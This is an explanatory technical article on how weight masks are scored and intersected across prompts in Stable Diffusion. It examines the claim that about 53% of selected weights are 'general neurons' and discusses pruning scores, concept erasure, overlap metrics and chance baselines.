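# General neurons in generative models: separating shared from concept-specific parameters by intersecting masks across prompts

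## Background: image generators, their weights and what a mask selects

Stable Diffusion is a model that turns a written prompt into a picture using close to a billion learned numbers, called weights. To change how such a model draws a particular thing, researchers often start by scoring the weights in part of the network for a prompt about that thing and selecting those with the highest scores. The weights selected for different things partly overlap. In *Continual Personalization for Diffusion Models*, Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that in Stable Diffusion 1.5, about 53% of the weights selected for a prompt were selected for all the prompts they tried. They named these weights general neurons and interpreted them as serving image generation as a whole. However, a weight could score high for every prompt without doing anything that every picture needs, and telling the two cases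 apart requires some knowledge of what the weights are and where they sit in the network.

### How Stable Diffusion makes a picture

*High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced the design, which moves the most computationally intensive part of image generation out of pixel space. An autoencoder compresses an image into a much smaller grid of numbers, called a latent, and can expand a latent back into an image. A text encoder turns the prompt into a list of vectors, one for each token (a word or a piece of a word). Guided by these vectors, the denoiser, a U-Net network, generates a latent for the autoencoder to expand. The denoiser is by far the largest part, with about 860 million parameters against 123 million for the text encoder, according to the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026).

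To train the denoiser, one takes the latent of a captioned image, adds random noise $\epsilon$ to it, and adjusts the weights until the network predicts that noise well:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \tau(y))\|^2$$

Here $z_t$ is the noisy latent at step $t$, $y$ is the caption and $\tau$ is the text encoder. Generation runs in reverse, starting from a latent of pure noise. At each step, the denoiser estimates the noise and the sampling procedure removes some of it. This repeats, often 50 times, until the latent is clean and ready for the decoder. Models that generate by repeated denoising are called diffusion models. The denoiser applies the same weights at every step, but to a different latent.

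The prompt gets into the denoiser through cross-attention layers. Write $f$ for the image features, one row per position in the latent, and $c$ for the text features, one row per token. The layer computes queries, keys and values with three weight matrices,

$$Q = fW^q,\quad K = cW^k,\quad V = cW^v,$$

and then

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d'}}\right)V,$$

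where $d'$ is the length of a key. Each position in the picture has a query, and the layer compares it with the key of every token. The softmax turns those comparisons into shares that add up to one, and the position receives a mixture of the token values in those shares. Roughly, the key matrix governs where in the picture a word has influence and the value matrix governs what the word contributes there.

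Only $W^k$ and $W^v$ receive the text, which made them the natural place to look for concepts. Kumari, Zhang and colleagues (2022) provide some evidence for this choice in *Multi-Concept Customization of Text-to-Image Diffusion*. They retrained a whole diffusion model on pictures of a new concept and measured the relative change in each layer's weights. The cross-attention layers, which hold 5% of the parameters, changed the most. They then found that training only the key and value matrices was enough to learn the concept. Liao and colleagues search for their masks in the same two matrices. Because the text features stay the same through all the denoising steps, one can score these weights without generating an image.

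Feed-forward layers are the other place where people look. A feed-forward layer treats each position separately, first expanding its vector $z$ into a longer one and then projecting that back:

$$h = \sigma(W_1 z),\qquad z' = W_2 h$$

The function $\sigma$ is a fixed nonlinearity. *ConceptPrune* (Chavhan, Li and Hospedales, 2024) scored the entries of $W_2$ in the 16 feed-forward layers of Stable Diffusion 1.5. It had to run the denoiser and collect scores at each step because $h$ depends on the state of the picture.

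To generate text, a language model passes the tokens so far through many attention and feed-forward layers, predicts the next token, appends it and repeats. Its feed-forward layers have much the same form as the one above, and much of the research on neurons in language models focuses on them.

Stable Diffusion 1.5 keeps text separate from image, but a newer design does not. *Diagnosing and Correcting Concept Omission in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers* (2026) describes this design, in which text vectors and image patches join one sequence and attend to each other in both directions. *Exploring Attention Sinks in Text-to-Image Transformers from Diffusion and Autoregressive Models* (2026) lists Stable Diffusion 3, FLUX.1 and Qwen-Image among the models that use it. In these models, the text vectors pick up information about the picture as it forms. A key or value matrix for text therefore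 no longer receives the prompt alone, and its scores would presumably have to take the denoising steps into account too.

### Two things called a neuron

Image papers and language papers mean different things by "neuron". *Cones* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to find the neurons for one subject in a diffusion model, and its neurons are parameters of the attention layers, or single entries of a weight matrix. Chavhan and colleagues use the term "weight neurons" and warn that these differ from neurons in the sense of a layer's outputs. Language papers usually use "neuron" to mean one of a layer's outputs. In *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning*, Onami, Ma and colleagues (2026) use it for one hidden activation, which they switch off by setting its value to zero.

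Here, a *weight* is one entry of a matrix. A *unit* is one hidden dimension of a layer, such as one component of $h$ above, and has one activation value per token. The "general neurons" of Liao and colleagues are weights.

Masking a unit removes more than masking a weight. Setting unit $j$ to zero has the same effect as setting the whole $j$-th column of $W_2$ to zero. In a layer with 1,000 units and 300 outputs, $W_2$ has 300,000 weights. Switching off one unit disables 300 of them, while a mask over weights can remove one of those 300 and keep the other 299. Percentages of units and percentages of weights also aren't directly comparable. The top 0.5% of units that Onami and colleagues select in the language model Qwen3-8B is 5,529 units, while the 0.12% of weights that Chavhan and colleagues remove from Stable Diffusion is roughly a million weights.

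### Masks and how to combine them

A mask is a table of zeros and ones with the same shape as the weight matrix, and a one marks a selected weight. Three operations are enough for nearly all work with multiple masks. AND keeps a weight that both masks select, OR keeps a weight that at least one selects, and AND NOT keeps a weight that the first mask selects and the second does not.

This table uses an example matrix with five weights. The prompts follow the conference slides of Liao and colleagues, but the zeros and ones are invented.

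| Mask | w1 | w2 | w3 | w4 | w5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A retriever sitting | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A retriever running in the ocean | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Retriever masks joined by OR | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Retriever masks joined by AND (base mask) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A can on a table | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Buildings along a river | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Can and buildings joined by AND (general mask) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
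| Base mask AND NOT general mask (concept mask) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The base mask holds what the retriever prompts have in common. The general mask holds what unrelated prompts have in common. Taking the second out of the first leaves w2, the only weight that both retriever prompts select and the unrelated prompts do not share. In symbols,

$$M^{\text{concept}} = M^{\text{base}} \wedge \neg M^{\text{general}}.$$

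Adding a prompt can only shrink a mask combined with AND or enlarge one combined with OR, so the mask depends on the number of prompts as well as their content.

Liao and colleagues describe the sign $\wedge$ in this formula as "OR". That must be a slip, because OR would add weights to the base mask, while their text describes removing some. Liu and colleagues use the opposite convention for the mask, in which zero marks a selected weight and one marks the rest. They multiply the weights directly by this mask, which switches the selected ones off.

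### Adding a concept, removing a concept

People want such masks for two purposes. The first is to add something the model has never seen, such as a user's own dog, from a handful of photographs. Ordinary retraining can do this but tends to damage the model's ability to draw other things. When Kumari and colleagues taught a model the word "moongate" (a circular garden gate) without countermeasures, the prompt "photo of a moon" produced pictures resembling moongates. *DreamBooth* (2022), which introduced a widely used method for this task, reports a similar problem called language drift, in which a model retrained on one dog gradually loses the ability to draw other dogs. Users who add several concepts one after another also risk having later ones overwrite earlier ones.

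The second job is to remove a concept, such as nudity, a living artist's style or a trademarked character. Chavhan and colleagues do this by setting the selected weights to zero, with no retraining. Here too, the change can affect other concepts. When they erased the English springer, they also erased a few related dog breeds. *Forget-It-All* (Deng, Hui and colleagues, 2026) studied erasing many concepts at once and found that zeroing every weight that appears in at least one concept mask severely degrades the images, since many of those weights also help form ordinary images.

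For both adding and erasing concepts, the obvious remedy is to find the weights that all prompts share and leave them unchanged. Mistakes are more serious in erasure, though. When adding a concept, wrongly protecting a weight leaves slightly less room for learning, and the remaining weights may well compensate. In erasure, wrongly protecting a weight may preserve part of the unwanted concept, and wrongly zeroing one may harm every image the model generates afterwards.

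### Measuring success and damage

Most of the scores in this field come from other neural networks. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) introduced CLIP, a pair of encoders, one for images and one for text, whose developers trained them together to predict which caption belongs with which image. Both encoders produce vectors in the same space, and the cosine of the angle between two vectors serves as a similarity score. CLIP text similarity, or CLIP-T, compares a generated image with its prompt. CLIP image similarity, or CLIP-I, compares generated images with the reference photographs, averaged over all pairs:

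$$\text{CLIP-I} = \frac{1}{nm}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{m} v(x_i)\cdot v(\hat{x}_j)$$

The $x_i$ are the $n$ reference photographs, the $\hat{x}_j$ are the $m$ generated images, and $v$ gives the CLIP vector, scaled to length one.

CLIP-I can miss differences between similar subjects, because CLIP may place two different yellow clocks close together when the same caption fits both. *DreamBooth* therefore proposed computing the same average with vectors from DINO, an image encoder that is trained without labels and so isn't taught to ignore differences between members of a class. In the *DreamBooth* tests, real photographs of the same subject score 0.885 on CLIP-I and 0.774 on DINO, while images from its method on Stable Diffusion score 0.803 and 0.668.

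Neither image score means much alone. *Adaptive Subspace Projection for Generative Personalization* (2026) points out that both can rise because the background, colours or pose match, regardless of how well the subject is preserved. A model that reproduced the reference photographs would score very well on both but badly on CLIP-T, which is why papers report the scores together. The scales also vary from paper to paper. For Textual Inversion, a method that trains only a new word vector, *DreamBooth* gives a CLIP-T of 0.255 and Liao and colleagues give 72.69. Most of that gap must come from scaling, so comparisons are only safe within one table.

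For damage to everything else, the usual measure is the Fréchet Inception distance, or FID, from *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017). One runs a set of real images and a set of generated ones through Inception, an image classifier, and records the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of its internal features for each set. With $r$ for real and $g$ for generated,

$$\text{FID} = \|\mu_r-\mu_g\|^2 + \text{Tr}\,\Sigma_r + \text{Tr}\,\Sigma_g - 2\,\text{Tr}\sqrt{\Sigma_r\Sigma_g}.$$

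A lower FID means that the two sets of images look more alike as sets, but it doesn't necessarily mean that the individual images are better. *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* (Lee and Kim, 2026) studied Stable Diffusion 1.5 on COCO, the collection of captioned photographs that most erasure papers also use. More denoising steps improved the individual images, as scored by a model of human preference, but made FID worse. Two thirds of the rise in FID came from a shift along one direction in feature space, towards simple pictures of a single object.

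The erasure literature has similar oddities. In the comparison by Deng and colleagues, the unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 has an FID of 14.04. Removing nudity with an older method called Forget-Me-Not lowers the FID to 13.54, nominally an improvement. Yet CLIP-T on COCO also falls, from 31.34 to 30.43, so the edited model matches its prompts slightly less well.

A more direct test of whether an object has been erased is to generate pictures of it and check whether a classifier still recognizes it. Chavhan and colleagues generated 500 images for each of ten object classes and recorded how often the top prediction of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, was correct. Deng and colleagues report an average of about 90% over those ten classes for the unedited Stable Diffusion 1.5, and a successful erasure brings the erased class close to zero. A model that produced only noise would score near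 zero too, so papers also report accuracy on the classes that should survive. That number can mislead if read alone. In a test with five classes to erase and five to keep, Forget-Me-Not kept 76.9% accuracy on the second five, among the better results, but it still scored 48.9% on the five it was supposed to erase.

ResNet-50 has no classes for artistic styles, so Chavhan and colleagues use CLIP similarity between the image and a prompt naming the artist, and a lower score counts as success. For nudity, papers count detections by a program called NudeNet, and the count depends on the confidence threshold. Deng and colleagues use a threshold of 0.6, while *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) uses 0.45, which flags more images for the same model.

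## Scoring the weights and making a mask for one prompt

A mask starts from a number for every weight that estimates how much it contributes for a given prompt. Image researchers borrowed theirs from pruning, the practice of shrinking a network by setting many of its weights to zero. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, proposed a method called Wanda, for "weights and activations". It multiplies the magnitude of a weight by the strength of the input that the weight receives:

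$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\cdot\|X_j\|_2$$

Here $W_{ij}$ connects input feature $j$ to output $i$, and $X_j$ contains that feature's value for each token in the calibration prompts. The norm $\|X_j\|_2$ is the square root of the sum of the squared values.

The Wanda score $S_{ij}$ is exactly the size of the change in a layer's own output, over all tokens together, when only the weight $W_{ij}$ is set to zero. At each token, the weight adds $W_{ij}$ times the input to output $i$, so zeroing it removes that amount. The score doesn't account for how later layers alter the effect of the change. It also ignores that removing two weights together can do more or less damage than their scores suggest, because their inputs may rise and fall together.

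The Wanda score includes input size as well as weight magnitude because a weight of 0.1 on an input of 50 contributes more than a weight of 0.9 on an input of 2. Large differences in input size are common in large language models, where a few hidden features can be about 100 times larger than typical ones. When Sun and colleagues removed half the weights of the language model LLaMA-7B by magnitude alone, its perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) rose from 5.68 to 17.29. With the Wanda score, it rose only to 7.26. SparseGPT, a pruning method that, unlike Wanda, accounts for correlated inputs and adjusts the remaining weights, reached 7.22 but took 203 seconds to compute its scores, compared with about half a second for Wanda.

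These results concern the lowest-scoring weights, which pruning removes, while work on concepts uses the highest-scoring ones. The low-scoring half of a model is mostly dispensable, but that doesn't establish that the highest-scoring weights for "cat" have anything to do with cats, which needs separate evidence.

### Ranking within each row

The mask assigns a one to the top $k$% of weights by score. The result depends on which weights are ranked together. Wanda ranks each weight only against the others in its row, which feed the same output, so every output keeps the same share of its inputs. If the whole layer were ranked together, an output whose weights are all small might keep none.

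For language models, ranking weights within each row works clearly better than ranking them across the layer. On LLaMA-7B, Sun and colleagues got a perplexity of 7.26 with the first method and 7.95 with the second, and they saw the same pattern in the two other model families they tried. But ranking across the layer worked slightly better on two image classifiers, and they suggest that the advantage of ranking within rows might be unique to language models.

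There is little evidence on image generators. Deng and colleagues used a related score to erase ten object classes from Stable Diffusion, and compared ranking weights within rows, ranking them within layers, and a stricter rule that selects a weight only if it passes both rankings. A classifier still recognized the erased objects in 2.4% of images with the row ranking, 2.8% with the layer ranking and 1.9% with the stricter rule. Methods that erased more had lower CLIP-T scores on ordinary captions: 29.67 for the row ranking, 29.82 for the layer ranking and 29.46 for the stricter rule. These differences are small, so ranking within rows looks more like an inherited convention than a requirement for image models.

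Ranking weights within columns would give every prompt the same mask. All the weights in a column multiply the same input and so share one norm, which means their order depends only on magnitude. Liao and colleagues write the key matrix with text features along its rows and take the top scorers in each row. Read literally, their equations rank weights within one input, so all prompts would share 100% of their selected weights. They measured about 53%, so in practice their rows must be outputs, as they are in Wanda.

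This example uses invented numbers for one row of five weights, where the mask keeps the top two. Each cell gives the input norm and then the score, and the selected weights are in bold.

| Weight | Magnitude | "cat" | "house" | "boat" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 10 → **9.0** | 10 → **9.0** | 9 → **8.1** |
| 2 | 0.5 | 6 → **3.0** | 4 → 2.0 | 3 → 1.5 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 4 → 1.6 | 7 → **2.8** | 5 → 2.0 |
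| 4 | 0.3 | 5 → 1.5 | 5 → 1.5 | 8 → **2.4** |
| 5 | 0.1 | 8 → 0.8 | 9 → 0.9 | 8 → 0.8 |

The masks are {1, 2} for "cat", {1, 3} for "house" and {1, 4} for "boat". Weights 2, 3 and 4 each enter the mask only for the prompt that makes their input unusually strong. Weight 1 is in all three masks and would stay there unless its input norm fell from about 10 to about 2, but the scores don't measure whether a picture needs it. Weight 5 has a strong input for all three prompts but is never selected, because its magnitude is so small that it would need an input norm above 24 even for "boat". A weight can therefore miss the mask because its magnitude is small or because its input is weak.

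The input norms affect the mask only through their ratios, so doubling every norm leaves it unchanged. Weight 1 is 1.8 times as large as weight 2, so weight 2 scores higher only when its input norm is more than 1.8 times weight 1's input norm. The mask density is the same for every prompt, however long or vivid.

A drawback of fixing the density in each row is that the mask can include weights with low scores. Suppose the layer had a second row whose magnitudes were a tenth of those above. For "cat", its top score would be 0.9, lower than the 1.5 of weight 4 in the first row, which the mask leaves out. Ranking within each row would still select two weights from the second row, while ranking across the layer would select none. For every prompt, some weights are therefore selected only because the others in their row score even lower.

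### Which layer to score

Methods for adding concepts usually score the key and value matrices of cross-attention. Liao and colleagues chose these because the cross-attention layers changed most in Kumari and colleagues' retraining experiment. The two matrices hold about 3% of the model's weights, which keeps the search small. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *C2P-VAR*, also stay within cross-attention, though their model generates images from coarse to fine instead of by denoising. They found that updating the feed-forward layers often made similar concepts interfere with each other.

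Chavhan and colleagues chose the second feed-forward matrix for erasing concepts, following research on language models that linked feed-forward units to particular tasks. Deng and colleagues later tested this choice by zeroing the selected weights in one kind of matrix at a time, first to erase ten object classes and then to erase nudity. The matrices they tested included those in self-attention, in which the positions of the picture attend to each other.

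| Matrix edited | Erased objects still recognized (%) | CLIP-T after erasing objects | Nudity detections |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3 | 31.42 | 743 |
| Feed-forward, first | 7.0 | 27.82 | 56 |
| Feed-forward, second | 1.9 | 29.46 | 32 |
| Cross-attention keys | 38.9 | 29.74 | 126 |
| Cross-attention values | 73.4 | 30.83 | 240 |
| Self-attention keys | 78.4 | 30.72 | 205 |
| Self-attention values | 80.8 | 30.91 | 190 |

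The second feed-forward matrix is the best place to erase from. Erasing from the keys gave erratic results, with recognition of garbage trucks falling from 89.1% to 0.7% but recognition of French horns falling only from 98.4% to 97.8%. Zeroing the top weights in the value matrices left most objects easy to recognize.

This counts against the view that the top-scoring value weights are where the model stores a concept. It isn't decisive, because the cut-offs were small and presumably tuned for the feed-forward matrix, and a broader cut in the attention layers might have removed more. Adding a concept also requires weights through which a small change can introduce it, and these may not be the weights whose removal destroys an existing concept.

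The general neurons of Liao and colleagues are in the key and value matrices, while the shared weights that erasure papers protect are in the feed-forward layers. The two sets of weights receive different inputs, so a finding about one doesn't necessarily apply to the other.

### Text features or hidden features

The choice of layer also settles which activations go into the score. For keys and values, the input is the text. Liao and colleagues have a captioning model describe each photograph of the concept and run the caption through the text encoder. They then score every key and value weight as

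$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\cdot\|c_j\|_2,$$

where $c_j$ holds the values of text feature $j$ across the tokens of the caption.

This formula doesn't include the noisy latent or the denoising step, so the mask for a given caption is the same at every denoising step and for every random starting point. All the cross-attention layers receive the same text features, so the caption affects every mask in the network through the same list of norms.

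The photographs affect the mask only through their captions. If a captioning model describes two golden retrievers in the same words, both dogs get the same mask, even if only one has a white paw. The generative model can learn what sets a user's own dog apart only later, when the selected weights are trained. The norm also pools over all tokens, so it doesn't record which word made a feature strong.

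A further problem is that the Wanda score can overstate the importance of key weights. Suppose a text feature has the same large value for every token. A key weight that multiplies this feature adds the same amount to one component of every key. At any position in the picture, the query's dot products with the keys then all shift equally, and the softmax cancels the shift. Removing the weight would not change the picture, although its Wanda score could be among the highest in its row. Real text features are unlikely to be perfectly constant, but the closer a feature is to constant, the more the score overstates its key weights. The same weight in a value matrix would affect the picture, because it would add a fixed amount at every position.

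The second feed-forward matrix takes the hidden features $h$ as input. Chavhan and colleagues obtain a separate mask for it at each of 50 denoising steps, using the same starting noise for prompts with and without the concept. This takes more computation, but the score can respond to what the model is generating. The score also depends partly on chance, because different starting noise produces different features. Deng and colleagues average over ten generated samples per concept. With one sample, 2.7% of the erased objects remained recognizable, compared with 1.9% with ten. Increasing the number to twenty made no difference.

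With hidden features, one also has to combine the masks from different steps into one. Chavhan and colleagues join the masks of the early steps by OR, using the first 9 steps for nudity, 10 for objects and artistic styles, and 20 for changing a person's gender. They suggest that styles and objects take form early and that later steps fill in fine detail. OR keeps every weight that makes the cut-off in at least one of these steps. With a cut-off of 2% at each step, ten steps could select anywhere from 2% of the weights, if they are the same each time, to 20%, if they are different each time.

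Deng and colleagues average over the steps to avoid rewarding brief spikes. Half of their combined score is the weight's mean score over the steps, and the other half is the share of steps in which the weight ranks near the top, usually in the top 5%. The share always lies between zero and one, but the mean depends on the raw size of weights and activations, so the real balance between them can differ from layer to layer. They too found that the first 10 steps were enough in most cases.

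### Where to make the cut

The cut-offs differ by more than a factor of ten. Liao and colleagues take the top 30% of each row. Chavhan and colleagues take 1% for nudity, 2% for objects and artistic styles, and 5% for gender. Deng and colleagues take between 0.7% and 3%.

Much of this follows from what happens to the selected weights. An eraser sets them to zero, and zeroing the strongest 30% of every row would probably wreck the model. Someone adding a concept only trains them, and a wide first selection leaves some weights to train after later steps narrow it. Erasers also adjust the cut-off based on results. Deng and colleagues recommend 0.7% for seven of their ten objects, but 3% for parachutes, golf balls and gas pumps. They present the larger value as a remedy for concepts that are hard to forget. The size of such a mask therefore reflects which setting worked and doesn't measure how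 many weights a concept occupies.

The cut-off also affects which weights look general. The row of five weights from above shows how:

| Weights kept | "cat" | "house" | "boat" | In all three masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | {1} | {1} | {1} | {1} |
| 2 | {1, 2} | {1, 3} | {1, 4} | {1} |
| 3 | {1, 2, 3} | {1, 2, 3} | {1, 3, 4} | {1, 3} |
| 4 | {1, 2, 3, 4} | {1, 2, 3, 4} | {1, 2, 3, 4} | {1, 2, 3, 4} |

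Weight 3 is specific to "house" when each mask keeps two weights but shared by all three prompts when each keeps three, even though the weight and the prompts are the same. As the masks keep more weights, the shared portion of each falls from 100% to 50%, then rises to 67% and back to 100%. Any percentage of general neurons, including the 53% in Stable Diffusion, therefore depends on the cut-off.

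### Gradient scores

The main alternative replaces the strength of the input with a gradient. One runs the model, computes the loss $L$, and works backwards through the network to find how much a small change in each weight would alter that loss. If the gradient stayed constant all the way to zero, removing a weight $w$ would change the loss by

$$\left|w\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}\right|.$$

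Gradient-based scores account for everything between the weight and the final output, which the Wanda score leaves out. For example, a key-projection weight whose effect the softmax cancels would get a gradient of zero. In a diffusion model, the gradient also depends on the noisy latent and the denoising step, even for weights whose only input is the text, so the mask would no longer be independent of the image.

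Gradient-based scoring needs a backward pass for every example, which takes more time and much more memory than a forward pass. It also needs a loss, which for a diffusion model requires images as well as prompts. These requirements are no obstacle when a user supplies photographs of a dog, since training on them computes gradients anyway. Li and colleagues use the size of the gradient alone to pick the weights they train. But for a general mask built from a list of varied prompts, someone would first have to find or generate an image for each prompt.

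Using gradients doesn't guarantee a better ranking either. Sun and colleagues tried four loss-based scores from earlier pruning papers on LLaMA-7B, removing half the weights at once. Perplexity was between 89 and 349, compared with 7.26 for Wanda. The comparison is a little unfair, because the earlier papers designed these scores for pruning before or during training. *Wanda++* (Yang, 2025) adds gradients computed within one block of the network at a time to the Wanda score. This improved perplexity by up to 32% over Wanda, and pruning a seven-billion-parameter model still took under ten minutes on one GPU.

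## Measuring how far the masks of different prompts agree

Scoring several prompts gives several masks of the same size, which partly overlap. Liao and colleagues measured this overlap using 100 varied image descriptions written by GPT. For each description, they made a mask of the top 30% of the cross-attention key and value weights. They then tracked the percentage of selected weights that all the masks shared as they added more descriptions. This percentage is 100% by definition with one description, but it fell as they added others and levelled off near 53%.

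The 53% is a share of the weights in one mask. It can't be a share of all the scored weights, because each mask contains only 30% of them. The weights shared by all the masks are therefore 0.53 × 0.30, or about 16%, of the scored weights. The other 14% in each mask are missing from at least one other description's mask. Since the key and value matrices hold about 3% of the model's weights, the shared weights make up roughly half a percent of Stable Diffusion.

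The curve could only fall or stay flat, so its levelling off is the informative part. Suppose a weight enters the mask for 95% of descriptions, a recurrence rate $f$ of 0.95. If descriptions are independent draws, its chance of being in all of 20 masks is $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%, and its chance of being in all of 100 is about 0.6%. Even a weight with a recurrence rate of 99% has only a 37% chance of being in all 100. If many weights had rates like these, the curve would still be dropping noticeably at the hundredth description. Most of the 53% must therefore be weights that almost no description of this sort removes from the mask.

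### What "overlap" can mean

Papers use the word "overlap" for at least three quantities. For two masks $A$ and $B$, one can report the share of $A$ that also lies in $B$, or the intersection over union (IoU), which divides the same count by the number of weights in either mask:

$$s = \frac{|A\cap B|}{|A|},\qquad J = \frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}.$$

For $K$ masks, one can report the share of one mask that lies in all the others,

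$$s_K = \frac{|M_1\cap M_2\cap\dots\cap M_K|}{|M_1|},$$

which is the natural reading of the 53% curve.

If two masks of equal size share a fraction $s$ of their weights, their IoU is $J = s/(2-s)$, which is smaller than $s$ unless the masks are identical or share nothing. Masks that share half their weights have an IoU of 0.33.

Neither of the pairwise measures determines $s_K$. In the earlier example with five weights, the masks were {1, 2} for "cat", {1, 3} for "house" and {1, 4} for "boat". Each pair shares half its weights, with an IoU of one third, and weight 1 is in all three masks. If the mask for "boat" were {2, 3} instead, each pair would still share half its weights and have the same IoU, but no weight would be in all three. Agreement between pairs can therefore be high even when there are no general neurons.

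In *Memorized Images in Diffusion Models share a Subspace*, Chavhan, Bohdal and colleagues (2024) studied prompts that make Stable Diffusion 1.5 reproduce training images. They drew ten sets of ten such prompts, made a mask for each set with the Wanda score, and averaged the IoU over all pairs of masks. The average was high throughout denoising, and they concluded that memorized prompts activate a common part of the model. The average IoU alone doesn't establish that, but their pruning test gives more direct evidence. Zeroing the weights found with one set of prompts also reduced copying for memorized prompts outside that set.

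### Changing a prompt one word at a time

The 53% curve shows how much of the mask stays the same across prompts, but not whether the rest depends on the prompt or is noise. Liao and colleagues tested this with a series of 11 prompts. The first, "Rainy beach, orange sky, palm trees, green sand, calm ocean", had five adjective-noun pairs. They replaced one word at a time, changing "calm ocean" to "wild ocean" and then to "wild horse", until the eleventh prompt had none of the original words. They then compared the masks of every pair of prompts.

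Neighbouring prompts, which differ in one word, had overlaps between 0.78 and 0.90. Replacing "calm" with "wild" gave 0.84, and replacing "ocean" with "horse" gave 0.78, the lowest value for any single replacement. The first and last prompts had an overlap of 0.64. The table shows the decline from both ends of the series.

| Words that differ | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
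| Overlap with the first prompt | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Overlap with the last prompt | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.64 |

So the masks carry information about the prompt, on top of a large constant part. Their overlap isn't simply proportional to the number of words the prompts share. Overlap with the first prompt's mask stops falling after seven replacements, when three of the original words remain, while overlap with the last prompt's mask declines more steadily and doesn't clearly level off.

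Liao and colleagues call these values an "overlapping percentage" but don't define it. They use the term mean IoU when they compare the masks left after subtracting the general mask, which may suggest, but doesn't establish, that the matrix holds a different measure.

The meaning of the reported 0.64 depends on whether it is a share of one mask or an IoU. Suppose that 53% of every mask is constant and the rest is a random pick from the remaining weights. The variable part of a mask then covers 14% of the scored weights, chosen from the 84% that are not constant, so about 17% of it would also be in another mask by coincidence. Two masks would therefore share 0.53 + 0.47 × 0.17, or about 61% of their weights. If 0.64 is a share of one mask, the masks of two prompts with no words in common share little beyond the constant part and coincidental overlap. If it is an IoU, it corresponds to a share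 of 78%, and the two prompts must have something else in common, possibly their format, since both are lists of five short phrases separated by commas.

Liao and colleagues take the experiment as confirmation that their scoring identifies the concepts a prompt describes. This goes somewhat further than the data, because each replacement changed both the wording and the meaning, and the masks may reflect either one. Comparing paraphrases, which change the words but keep the meaning, would help separate the two. Some evidence from the feed-forward layers also suggests that agreement between masks need not depend on the content of the picture. In *Finding Dori*, Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2025) found that masks made with the Wanda score agreed about as well for different memorized images as for different text inputs that produced the same image.

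### How much overlap chance would produce

Even unrelated masks have some weights in common, and the number depends on their density $p$. If each mask includes each weight with probability $p$, independently of the other masks, then on average a fraction $p$ of the weights in mask $A$ are also in mask $B$.

For the IoU, a weight is in both masks with probability $p^2$ and in at least one with probability $2p - p^2$. Dividing gives

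$$\frac{p^2}{2p-p^2} = \frac{p}{2-p}.$$

The average of the ratio equals the ratio of the averages here, though this isn't true in general. Chung, Miasojedow and colleagues (2019) prove it in *Jaccard/Tanimoto similarity test and estimation methods for biological presence-absence data*, where the ones and zeros record which species live on which islands. They first fix the number of places where at least one of the two species occurs. The probability that any one of these places has both species is the ratio above, so the expected IoU equals that ratio however many places there are. Their general formula, $p_1p_2/(p_1+p_2-p_1p_2)$, also allows for different densities. Masks that take exactly 30% of each row aren't quite this random, but with so many weights the difference is negligible.

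For $K$ masks, a weight in the first one has to be in each of the other $K-1$. The probability of that is $p^{K-1}$.

| Density $p$ | Share of one mask, $p$ | IoU, $p/(2-p)$ | Share common to 20 masks, $p^{19}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 0.005 | 10⁻³⁸ |
| 5% | 5% | 0.026 | 2 × 10⁻²⁵ |
| 30% | 30% | 0.18 | 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

Denser masks agree more by chance on every measure, so interpreting an overlap requires knowing the masks' density. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tunes a Sparse Subnetwork in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that 60.5% of the weights changed by one training run also changed in another, but chance alone would produce 36.7%. Density can also make masks from a single model appear to agree. *Prompt-prompted Adaptive Structured Pruning for Efficient LLM Generation* (2024) reports that, in two language models, the top-scoring units for different texts had little in common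 in most layers unless the selected sets were large.

The overlaps in Stable Diffusion are far above chance. Two prompts with no words in common had an overlap of 0.64, while chance would give 0.30 or 0.18, depending on the measure. The gap is much wider when many masks are intersected. Liao and colleagues build their general mask from 20 prompts, and by chance only about 1 in 9 billion of the weights in one mask would also be in the other 19. They scored roughly 26 million weights, so the number expected in all 20 masks by chance is about 0.001. The observed 53% corresponds to about 4 million weights.

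### Why beating chance doesn't show shared function

The chance calculation assumes that masks are independent and that each one is equally likely to select any weight. A result far above chance means that at least one of these assumptions is wrong, but it doesn't identify which one or why. With ten million weights, the IoU of two independent 30% masks would typically be within about 0.0002 of its expected value, so even a tiny tendency to select the same weights would be statistically significant.

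A test for overlap can give false alarms when some elements are more likely than others to enter every set, as Wang, Zhao and Zhang (2015) showed by simulation in *Efficient Test and Visualization of Multi-Set Intersections*. They drew three sets of 200, 300 and 400 elements from a population of 1,000 and tested whether the three had more elements in common than chance predicts. When every element was equally likely to be drawn, the test gave a false alarm in 3.6% of runs. When 100 of the elements were twice as likely to be drawn as the others, false alarms rose to 17.8%, even though the draws were still independent. In a population of 10,000, the same 100 favoured elements made almost no difference, and Wang and colleagues consider their test safe when such elements are a small part of the population. Masks that take 30% of a row are much closer to the case of the smaller population, where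 the sets took between 20% and 40% of the elements.

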